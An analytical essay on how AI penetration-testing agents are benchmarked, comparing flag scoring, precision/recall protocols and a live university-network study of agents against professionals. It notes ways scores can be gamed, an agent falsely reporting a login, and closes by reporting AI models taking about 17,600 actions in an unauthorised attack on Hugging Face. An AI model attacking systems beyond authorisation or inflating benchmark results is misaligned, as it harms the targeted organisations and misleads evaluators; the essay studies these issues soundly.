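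A small application can have many more weaknesses than the one its designer planted. An agent normally passes XBEN-090, a blog application in the security company XBOW's set of CTF-style tasks, by recovering its single flag. For *From Controlled to the Wild*, security researchers examined the application as a penetration tester would and listed 20 weaknesses. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* says that flag scoring misses 18, perhaps because the other two help an agent reach the flag.

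Suppose two agents test an application with 20 known weaknesses. Agent A recovers the flag and reports the weakness it used. Agent B never finds the flag but reports nine distinct, real weaknesses and three false alarms.

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of real weaknesses that the agent reported. Agent A has a precision of 1/1 = 1 and a recall of 1/20 = 0.05. Agent B has a precision of 9/12 = 0.75 and a recall of 9/20 = 0.45.

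An F-score combines the two. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, while F0.5 gives more weight to precision, which suits a client who can't afford to chase many false alarms:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

For Agent A this is 0.0625/0.30, or about 0.21. For Agent B it is 0.422/0.6375, or about 0.66. A third agent, C, also misses the flag but reports 22 findings, 13 of them real.

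| | Flag score | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Agent C | 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

A ranks first by flag scoring but last by both F-scores. The two F-scores rank B and C in opposite orders, because C finds four more weaknesses than B but also reports six more false alarms. Whether B or C is better depends on how much time the client has to check findings.

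None of these scores measures severity. If the weakness A found gives an attacker control of the whole application and the nine B found are trivial, the client might well prefer A's report, even though it misses the other 19 weaknesses.

There is a little evidence that improving an agent's flag score can make it worse at finding weaknesses in real applications. The penetration-testing company Cobalt tuned its agents to the XBOW tasks and some practice applications until they solved 103 of the 104 XBOW tasks. Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* reports that this tuning made the agents worse on real applications, and that the company shelved the tuned version. Cobalt gives no figures for the decline and sells the untuned version, so this is weak evidence about how large the effect is.

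### How the Ethiack protocol works

*From Controlled to the Wild*, published in May 2026, sets out a way to score findings instead of flags. Five of its six authors work at Ethiack, a company that sells automated penetration testing. The protocol, EthiBench, starts with a list of the weaknesses experts know about in each target. The lists for the paper's experiments had 108 entries in total: 60 for vuln-bank, 28 for paygoat, and 20 for XBEN-090. Vuln-bank and paygoat are deliberately vulnerable open-source applications.

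Each entry describes one weakness. If the description is only that the application has a permissions flaw, almost any report about permissions will match it. If it specifies one way to find the flaw, an agent that found it another way may get no credit.

The agent receives a web address, but no source code, and an instruction to find and exploit every vulnerability. Afterwards, a language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, compares every finding with every entry on the list to determine whether they describe the same weakness. At this stage, one finding may match several entries, and several findings may match the same entry.

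A standard matching procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then pairs findings with entries, using each at most once and making as many pairs as possible. For example, one finding might be vague enough to match both "users can read other people's accounts" and "users can transfer other people's money", while a second matches only the entry about reading accounts. The algorithm pairs the vague finding with the entry about transfers and the specific one with the entry about reading accounts. This prevents double credit, but it also gives the agent the most credit the possible matches allow, so a vague finding can earn credit for a weakness that the agent never noticed.

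A finding that matches no entry counts as a false positive. A finding that matches an entry another finding has already matched counts as a duplicate and doesn't lower precision. An agent could therefore describe the same flaw ten times and still have a precision of 1, although the client would have to read all ten descriptions. The protocol reports the number of duplicates separately.

The protocol also counts how many different types of weakness the agent found and separately adds up points for severity, from 3 for a low-severity weakness to 50 for a critical one. If Agent A's single weakness were critical and Agent B's nine were all low-severity, A would score 50 points and B would score 27.

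To check the model judge, security researchers selected 50 findings they had already assessed, half real and half false. As the judge, GPT-5.4 Mini got about one wrong on average, usually by calling a real finding a duplicate. But the 25 real findings all matched different entries, so the test included no true duplicates and didn't measure how well the judge recognises them.

### What the tested systems found

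The experiment ran each of nine combinations of system and model three times on every target. Strix and PentAGI, two open-source penetration-testing systems, each ran with four models, and Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the four combinations with the highest F1. Its values are approximate because they are calculated from Claude Code's precision of 81.24% and the differences the paper reports between combinations.

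| System and model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45% | 58% | 70% |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 44% | 54% | 62% |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 30% | 44% | 60% |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 26% | 41% | 62% |

Even the best system missed more than half of the known weaknesses in a typical run. With the same model, PentAGI found many more weaknesses than Strix, but about three in ten of its findings were false alarms, compared with one in twenty for Strix. PentAGI is well ahead on F1, but the two are level on F0.5, which gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. A firm that tests hundreds of applications might choose Strix because it couldn't check all of PentAGI's false alarms.

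Precision was particularly low on the CTF application, where even systems that reported few findings had many false alarms. On paygoat, Claude Code's false alarms built up quickly in the second half of its runs, so stopping it earlier might have improved the report while losing few real findings.

With only three runs each, some of these differences are uncertain. PentAGI leads Strix by 12 points in F1 when both use Sonnet, but the p-value is 0.058, just above the usual threshold for significance. Ethiack argues that the gap is real anyway, because the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the variation between runs) is a very large 2.17. But the effect size comes from the same six results as the p-value, so it isn't separate evidence that the difference is real, as more runs would be.

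Strix with Sonnet gained the most from pooling its three runs. Its recall nearly doubled while its precision stayed high, giving it the best pooled F0.5 of all nine combinations. PentAGI with Sonnet scored a lower F0.5 when pooled than its single runs did on average. According to Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, 75% of the real weaknesses PentAGI with Sonnet found on the CTF application turned up in all three runs, so repeating the test added few new ones.

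Running an agent repeatedly can make its pooled report worse. Suppose Agent B from the invented example finds the same nine weaknesses in each of three runs but raises three different false alarms each time. The pooled report has nine real findings and nine false ones, so precision falls from 0.75 to 0.50 and F0.5 from 0.66 to 0.49. Anyone running an agent repeatedly therefore needs a way to filter its findings.

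The paper left out Ethiack's agent, Hackian. The company tested it separately and reported an F1 about 12 points above Claude Code's with the same model. It acknowledged that readers should distrust a company whose product wins on the company's own benchmark, and pointed out that the targets, lists and scoring software are public.

Newer models do much better. In Ethiack's *Strategy is Key*, Hackian with Claude Opus 5 reached a precision of about 95% and an F1 of about 80% in single runs, which implies that it found roughly 70% of the listed weaknesses. Its F1 rose to about 90% when Ethiack pooled three runs. Pooling lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's F1, again because of false alarms. Ethiack had updated its lists of weaknesses since the earlier results, so the comparison with them is inexact.

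### How much people find

People miss weaknesses too, so a recall of 45% is not as poor as it sounds. The penetration-testing company NetSPI trains new consultants for six months and then has them test a fixed set of applications. Its benchmark, EchoBench, has 184 known findings in five web applications. NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* reports that the trainees averaged 64.6% precision and 57.9% recall. About a third of their reported findings failed strict checking, and they missed about two-fifths of the weaknesses.

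These are junior testers, and NetSPI's applications aren't the ones Ethiack used, so comparing the two sets of figures can't establish whether agents are better or worse than people. The trainees' F1 ranged from 38.9% on one application to 71.2% on another, a wider gap than between any two systems in the table above. An F1 of 58% could therefore be excellent on one application and mediocre on another.

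NetSPI divides an agent's result by the trainees' result on the same application. It does this for F1, for recall on easy, moderate and hard findings, for recall across types of weakness, and for performance on bad runs. It then multiplies the four ratios and takes the fourth root, so that strength in one area can't hide a serious weakness in another. An agent that equals the trainees on three measures but reaches only a tenth of their level on the fourth scores 56, whereas an ordinary average would give 78. NetSPI hadn't yet published any scores for agents when it described the method.

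Yu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving another 20 testers the same eight-hour task without a language model. The researchers weighted findings by severity, from 1 point for information with no demonstrated harm to 8 for complete control of a machine.

| | Findings | Severity points | Points per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers without a model (average) | 5.6 | 26.75 | 4.8 |
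| Testers with a model (average) | 15.3 | 65.95 | 4.3 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 22 | 76 | 3.5 |

The agent found the most weaknesses, but they were the least serious on average. A tester without a model had the highest individual score, 158 points. Testers without a model also reported 16 weaknesses that the other group missed, 11 of them high or critical in severity. A count of valid findings alone would not have shown these differences. The trial on a live university network also compared agents with professionals, including on false alarms.

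### Incomplete and wrong answer lists

Precision and recall are only as accurate as the list of weaknesses used to calculate them. In Yu and colleagues' study, the 40 testers across both groups reported 120 of the 128 distinct findings in the full catalogue. The other eight valid findings must have come only from the agent, in a single run. If the researchers had built their list from the human reports alone and never updated it, those eight would have counted as false alarms.

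Ethiack's protocol deals with this by having experts regularly review the findings that match no weakness on the list. If they confirm one, they add it to the list and recalculate every agent's scores. For example, if two of Agent B's three false alarms turn out to be real, the list grows to 22 weaknesses, B's precision rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and its F0.5 rises from 0.66 to 0.79. Agent A's recall falls slightly because the list is longer, even though its findings are the same.

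Such updates can favour the agents whose findings the experts review most. A company that runs its own product more often than its competitors' will check more of its product's unusual findings, and each one it confirms raises the product's score. There is no evidence that this affected Ethiack's results, but it could have, because *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* (Conde, 2026) describes building the lists through repeated testing and manual analysis. An evaluator could reduce this risk by having experts review the same number of unmatched findings from every agent, without telling them which agent reported each one.

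A benchmark's list of weaknesses can also include some that don't exist. EVMbench tests whether agents can find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, checked some of the benchmark's listed flaws and judged several serious ones invalid. One depended on a number wrapping around when it fell below zero, but the version of the programming language in use stops the program instead. Another supposedly let someone cancel an order twice and get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the information the second needs. An agent that repeated the original auditors' mistakes would score higher on recall than an otherwise equal agent that correctly left these flaws out.

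EVMbench also doesn't penalize false alarms. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* explains that a model judge reads the agent's whole report once for each known flaw and decides whether the report identifies it. The agent therefore has an incentive to include every suspicion, which would make a very poor report for a client.

Another problem with model judges is that they compare descriptions. Ethiack's judge receives a finding's title, description and steps to reproduce it, but doesn't carry out the steps. An agent could therefore get credit for a flaw it hadn't exploited if the description matched, whereas a plausible description alone wouldn't earn it a flag. Vuln-bank and paygoat come with public documentation of their weaknesses, so a model might even list some from memory. *From Controlled to the Wild* acknowledges that public targets carry this risk.

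Yu and colleagues avoided this by checking each claim against evidence of what the tester had done. They also gave no separate credit for consequences of the same break-in, such as copying more data from a database the tester already controlled. This is closer to how a careful client would read a report, but an expert has to spend time on every finding. A quicker compromise would be to use a model for the first round of matching and have experts rerun a random sample of the attacks.

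### Scoring the report itself

Even a perfect count of valid findings leaves out much of what the client pays for. Ethiack takes its severity points from the expert list, so an agent that calls a critical flaw minor still gets all 50. The judge doesn't see repair advice. PentAGI writes a full report, but the evaluators had models reduce it to separate findings before scoring, which removed the summary and the explanation of how the findings fit together. NetSPI concedes that F1 leaves out severity, clarity, the value of repair advice and the business context.

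Few studies score coverage, false alarms or the report. *Towards Supporting Penetration Testing Education with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on 15 tasks covering the main stages of a penetration test, but explicitly left out reporting. An early exception is PenHeal, which finds flaws and suggests repairs. According to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025), its repair advice was 32% more effective than PentestGPT's and it cost 46% less. PentestGPT is mainly meant to guide attacks, though, so it wasn't a demanding baseline for repair advice.

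Generating a report is now easy. *ICSSPulse* (2026), a tool for testing industrial control systems, uses GPT-4o-mini to write either a summary for managers or a technical report, and takes its repair advice from a published catalogue of defences. This advice is likely to be sound in general, but it may not suit a particular plant, and somebody who knows the plant would have to judge that.

People also have trouble getting accurate reports from models. In Yu and colleagues' study, nearly a fifth of the testers' interventions concerned organising results and writing them up, yet the model's reports could still be inaccurate or incomplete. An agent can therefore carry out an attack successfully but misinform the client about it.

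Evaluation of written reports is further along in security operations centres, whose analysts watch for attacks on an organisation. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) presents a checklist for judging these reports, based on analysts' knowledge and checked by several practitioners, and a system that guides a language model through it. A similar checklist for penetration testing could cover whether a manager would understand the summary and whether a stranger could repeat each attack. The model's judgements would need to be compared with those of clients as well as testers, because a tester may find a summary clear when a manager doesn't.

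Severity ratings should be easier to score. Two experts independently rated the 128 findings in Yu and colleagues' study and agreed on 115 of them (90%). An evaluator could compare an agent's own ratings with expert ratings like these. However, the scale covers how much control or access an attacker gains, not what a particular client would lose. Experts would probably agree less often about a client's losses, and the benchmark would need to describe the client in some detail.

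An evaluator could test the repair advice in a penetration-testing report by having an administrator or a second agent follow it, then checking whether the weakness disappears and the application still works. EVMbench's patch mode is a similar task, in which the agent changes a contract's code to remove a flaw without breaking the contract (Help Net Security, *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*).

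Retesting would also be simple to automate. CyberGym and BountyBench already include vulnerable and fixed copies of the same software. An evaluator could give an agent its earlier report and one of the two copies, without revealing which, and ask whether the vulnerability had been fixed. Some copies should have incomplete repairs, because an agent that only repeats its old attack might miss a slightly different one that still succeeds.

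## Whether CTF scores predict results on a live network

Testing whether CTF scores predict performance in real engagements requires comparing the same agents' results in both. Only one published study appears to have come close to this on a live network, and it compared the agents with professional testers.

### Ten professionals and several agents on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals attack the computer science network of a large university. Jones (2025) identifies the university as Stanford in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, and the researchers planted no weaknesses in it. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access.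 The comparison covers up to ten hours of active work.

The agents had the same scope and worked from the same kind of virtual machine. A researcher watched them throughout and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. The researchers worked with IT staff to check and fix the reported weaknesses.

Most of the agents ran in existing scaffolds, including Codex, Claude Code and CyAgent, which comes with Cybench. Lin and colleagues also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to sub-agents that can work in parallel. Before ARTEMIS submits a weakness, a separate component tries to reproduce it. One configuration of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and switched between five supervising models.

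| Participant | Submitted | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
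| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with mixed models outscored nine of the ten professionals, and ARTEMIS with GPT-5 outscored five, one of them by only 0.2 points. Both CyAgent runs scored below all ten. Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and the research system MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo, another research system, stalled during reconnaissance.

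The agents were less accurate than the people. The published percentages imply that 69 of the professionals' 71 submissions were valid (97%), compared with 27 of the agents' 41 (66%). In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code, but the server had only sent it back to the login page.

### How the live score works

Every valid finding earns points for severity and for technical complexity. A critical weakness is worth 8 severity points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. For complexity, the researchers rated how hard each weakness was to detect (D) and to exploit (E), both on a scale from 1 to 10. They then calculated:

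- D + E if the participant exploited the weakness
- D − 0.2 × E if the participant only verified it

Verifying a weakness means confirming that the conditions for it are present, without demonstrating harm. If a critical weakness rates 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation, a participant who exploits it gets 2 + 8 + 8 = 18 points, and one who only verifies it gets 2 − 1.6 + 8 = 8.4.

This formula keeps an agent from earning a high score by listing outdated software. But it also penalises a tester who leaves a fragile server alone and reports the flaw as probable, which is often the right choice for a client. Lin and colleagues acknowledge departing from standard practice, which favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

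The penalty affects who wins, but not whether ARTEMIS places near the top. Based on the published ratings, full credit for every valid finding would put the third professional first with 153 points, the original winner second with 139 and ARTEMIS with mixed models third with 112. If only severity points counted, the third professional would again come first and ARTEMIS second.

### Two scaffolds with the same model

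Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on Cybench. It solved 48.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5 in CyAgent solved 45.9%. These percentages correspond to 18 and 17 tasks out of 37, so the difference was probably one task. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as much as CyAgent did with the same model.

| Measure | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
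| Cybench | 48.6% | 45.9% | 35% |
| Live score | 53.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Live score with full credit for verified findings | 70 | 41 | 44 |
| Valid live findings | 6 | 4 | 4 |

ARTEMIS leads on every live measure, but its lead over CyAgent with GPT-5 shrinks to 1.7 times with full credit and 1.5 times if every valid finding counts equally. ARTEMIS earned 14 points for each of two servers that still had their factory passwords, which accounts for 28 of the 33.8 points between the two scaffolds in the live score.

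Logging in with a factory password takes little hacking skill, but the agent has to keep searching a large network until it finds a server that still uses one. ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours, whereas CyAgent stopped after just under two hours. CyAgent earned more points per hour. If someone had restarted it, it might have found more weaknesses or reported the same ones again.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved fewer Cybench tasks than GPT-5 in CyAgent but scored slightly higher on the live network. Across the three agents with both scores, the rank correlation is 0.5. That is almost no evidence of a relationship, because ranking three agents at random would give a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time.

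These results strongly suggest that a CTF score depends on the agent as well as the model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex, 19.4 in CyAgent and nothing in MAPTA or Incalmo. Wiz Research's *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark* likewise reports that one model's score can vary by more than 40 percentage points between agents.

The study can't establish how well CTF scores predict live results in general. Each configuration had only one run, and finding one more factory password would have moved CyAgent with GPT-5 above two of the professionals. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The engagement was much shorter than the usual one to two weeks. IT staff knew about it and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the scores may overstate what the agents could have done in an unannounced test.

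### What ARTEMIS missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a remote-access device with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, had trouble with the interface. It looked up known flaws in the device's software instead and reported minor configuration errors, but missed the much more serious weakness.

Text commands helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. An old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its login page, and the professionals gave up on the server. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line and got in.

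Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could have exploited the weaknesses it missed. They ran the GPT-5 version on four that people had found, with five levels of hints, for up to two hours each. It found three of the four with the most detailed hints, two with medium hints and two with slight ones. At the two vaguest levels combined, it succeeded in only one of eight attempts. The paper's text and table differ on which hints led it to the remote-access device.

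In tests with hints of varying detail, ARTEMIS found each of the four weaknesses at least once, so Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was noticing weaknesses, not exploiting them. That is plausible, but a detailed hint may also make a weakness easier to exploit. ARTEMIS found one weakness, a database flaw in a login page, only with the most detailed hint. Each combination of weakness and hint had only one run.

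*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar on practice machines. The researchers ran an older, human-operated version of PentestGPT with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. In the stalled runs they reviewed, the agent had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific idea for an attack. Giving the agent a record of what it had already explored didn't improve its results. A newer autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8 solved all three targets, but the solutions to those targets are public and may have been in the model's training data.

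Other evidence suggests that the difficulty is in carrying out the attack. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes research by Tarun Koyalwar on 54 vulnerable web applications. Models that failed had often identified the right weakness, but then sent malformed requests or attacked the wrong machine. Both accounts may be right. An agent given one vulnerable application has much less to notice than an agent on a network of 8,000 machines, so a larger share of its failures are likely to be mistakes in carrying out the attack.

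### Newer comparisons and the missing correlation

Later work offers useful comparisons, but none of it combines a live network with a group of professionals, as the university study did. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from mid-to-late 2025. The researchers built ten websites with weaknesses modelled on real breaches and hid a flag in each. The agents solved nine of the ten when pointed at one website at a time. They solved fewer when given the whole domain, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

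This is good evidence that pointing an agent at its target raises its score, because the websites were the same in both conditions. The difference may matter less to an attacker, since even the more expensive successes cost only $1 to $10 each.

Wiz Research and Irregular also tried an agent on a real security incident. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the intruder got in, while a human investigator found the exposed login page in about five minutes. The agent kept attacking three web directories from an earlier search. The comparison covers only one incident, and it favours the person, who had watched the agent fail before running a much broader search.

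No published study seems to correlate CTF scores with results in real engagements across many agents. AISI's comparison of narrow tasks with cyber ranges covers only a few models, and a range is still a simulation. A study of real engagements would be expensive. It would need about 29 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. At ten hours per run, even one run per agent would take 290 hours of supervised work on live systems.

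Unreliable scores would make the correlation between CTF and live-network results harder to detect. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.8, the CTF benchmark's reliability 0.9 and a single live run's reliability 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.54.

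Researchers would also need a harder CTF benchmark than Cybench, because the strongest models now score so close to 100% on it that their scores can't predict which of them will do best on a live network.

### Whether CTF results predict how people do at work

Employers have used CTFs to find talent for years, but there doesn't appear to be a good study of whether the results predict professional performance. The closest is *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks*, for which Wee, Bashir and Memon surveyed 195 people in 2016. All had entered CSAW, the university competition behind NYU CTF Bench, and 88 worked in cybersecurity. Respondents who were more confident in their security skills reported better competition results, more satisfaction with their jobs and a better fit with their employers.

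The survey didn't measure job performance, and confidence can't be used to infer how well competition results predict it. If confidence correlated at 0.5 with competition results and at 0.4 with job performance, the correlation between competition results and job performance could still be anything from −0.59 to 0.99.

*CTF Events in Cyber Skills and Strategy Workforce Development* (لذيذ, 2026) describes how Iraq's Ministry of Interior used a CTF in 2024 to recruit for its cybersecurity centre. An online round reduced 367 applicants to 64 finalists, who captured 53 flags in the final, 34 of them on a single web task. The finalists averaged fewer than one flag each, so the final could pick out a few strong players but could hardly rank the rest. The paper recommends tracking how the recruits perform at work, which would provide the missing evidence on whether CTF scores predict job performance.

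At least four of the ten professionals in the university study had passed the OSCP exam, and their live scores ranged from 25.4 to 68.4, so passing an exam may not predict live performance closely. The ten professionals' ratings of their own overall hacking skill correlate with their live scores at about 0.62, but with so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

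### Human and AI-assisted teams

Hack The Box, the training company whose machines several benchmarks use, compared human-only and AI-assisted teams in a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges in November 2025 (*Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*). Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 46% of the 958 human-only teams and 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one.

The company's headline figure is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. The company calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of influence to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve an easy challenge 40% of the time and a hard one 4% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 4, which average 3, although the AI-assisted teams solved only 2.1 times as many challenges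 overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

The advantage was smaller among the best teams. In the top 5%, the average ratio was 1.69, although AI-assisted teams were three to four times as fast. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may also have differed in skill.

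In August 2026, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reported results from that year's company competition. Accounts registered as AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams but submitted only 4.2% of all flags. Hack The Box cautions that this doesn't prove the agents caused the teams' success. Strong teams may have adopted agents earlier.

An employer reading a recent CTF result may be seeing the player's AI tools as much as the player's skill. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that the top 50 teams in the 2026 picoCTF competition all solved every challenge and finished with identical scores. The median time before someone first solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five minutes in 2026. The researchers attribute the change mainly to AI, although they couldn't see which tools players used. Neither finding measures professional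 performance, but even if older CTF results did predict it, recent ones may not.

### Understating attackers and overstating testers

He et al. conclude that benchmarks may overestimate what agents can do in real engagements. But Jones, writing for Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, argues that they underestimate real attack ability. Jones also points out that developers and researchers have cited modest benchmark results as evidence of limited risk.

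The university study partly supports Jones. An agent that scored 48.6% on Cybench took administrator control of real servers and outscored half the professionals. However, none of the professionals took Cybench, so there is no way to know what live result the agent's score should have predicted. If they had averaged 40%, the benchmark would have predicted the agent's live result fairly well.

A better argument that CTF scores understate live results is that an attacker may need only one way in, while a tester has to look for them all. Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses and an agent has a 20% chance of finding and exploiting each one independently. Its chance of getting in somewhere is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, but on average it finds and exploits only four weaknesses.

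| Chance of exploiting each weakness | Chance of getting in, 1 weakness | Chance of getting in, 20 weaknesses | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 99% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | Over 99.9% | 40% |

An agent with modest skill can therefore succeed as an intruder on a neglected network but do poorly as a tester. If the network has only one weakness, the intruder has no advantage over the tester. The example also assumes that the agent's chances of finding each weakness are independent, but an agent that can't use graphical interfaces will miss every weakness that requires one.

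Defenders also reduce the advantage. If they have a 10% chance of noticing the agent and shutting it out after each failed attempt, its chance of getting into the network with 20 weaknesses falls from 99% to about 71%. CTF tasks rarely include defenders, so a CTF score can also overstate attack ability. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to test agents against active defenders.

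Sperisen and colleagues retested CTF challenges that people had struggled with in an earlier study, even with eight hours and August 2025 chatbots. Claude Code with 2026 models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers infer that unskilled attackers can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. That seems reasonable for undefended systems with known flaws, but the experiment included no live targets.

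The evidence that CTF scores overstate fitness for penetration testing is mixed. Together, the ten professionals found 49 distinct weaknesses. ARTEMIS with mixed models reported nine valid ones, and eight of the ten professionals reported fewer. Nobody reported more than 13, so poor coverage was not limited to agents. False alarms were a clearer drawback of ARTEMIS. Two of the mixed-model version's 11 submissions were invalid, as were five of the GPT-5 version's 11. No agent went out of scope, although the researchers were watching and ready to intervene.

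CyAgent with GPT-5 is a better example of a Cybench score that overstates performance on a live network. It scored almost the same as ARTEMIS with GPT-5 on Cybench, but on the live network it found only four valid weaknesses, all of medium severity. Every professional found at least one critical weakness. A client could not have predicted the difference between the two agents from their Cybench scores.

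In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models took roughly 17,600 actions across the company's cloud infrastructure, internal networks and source code, according to PentesterLab (2026). The intrusion is strong evidence that the models could attack a real company, but it would also have disqualified them as penetration testers.
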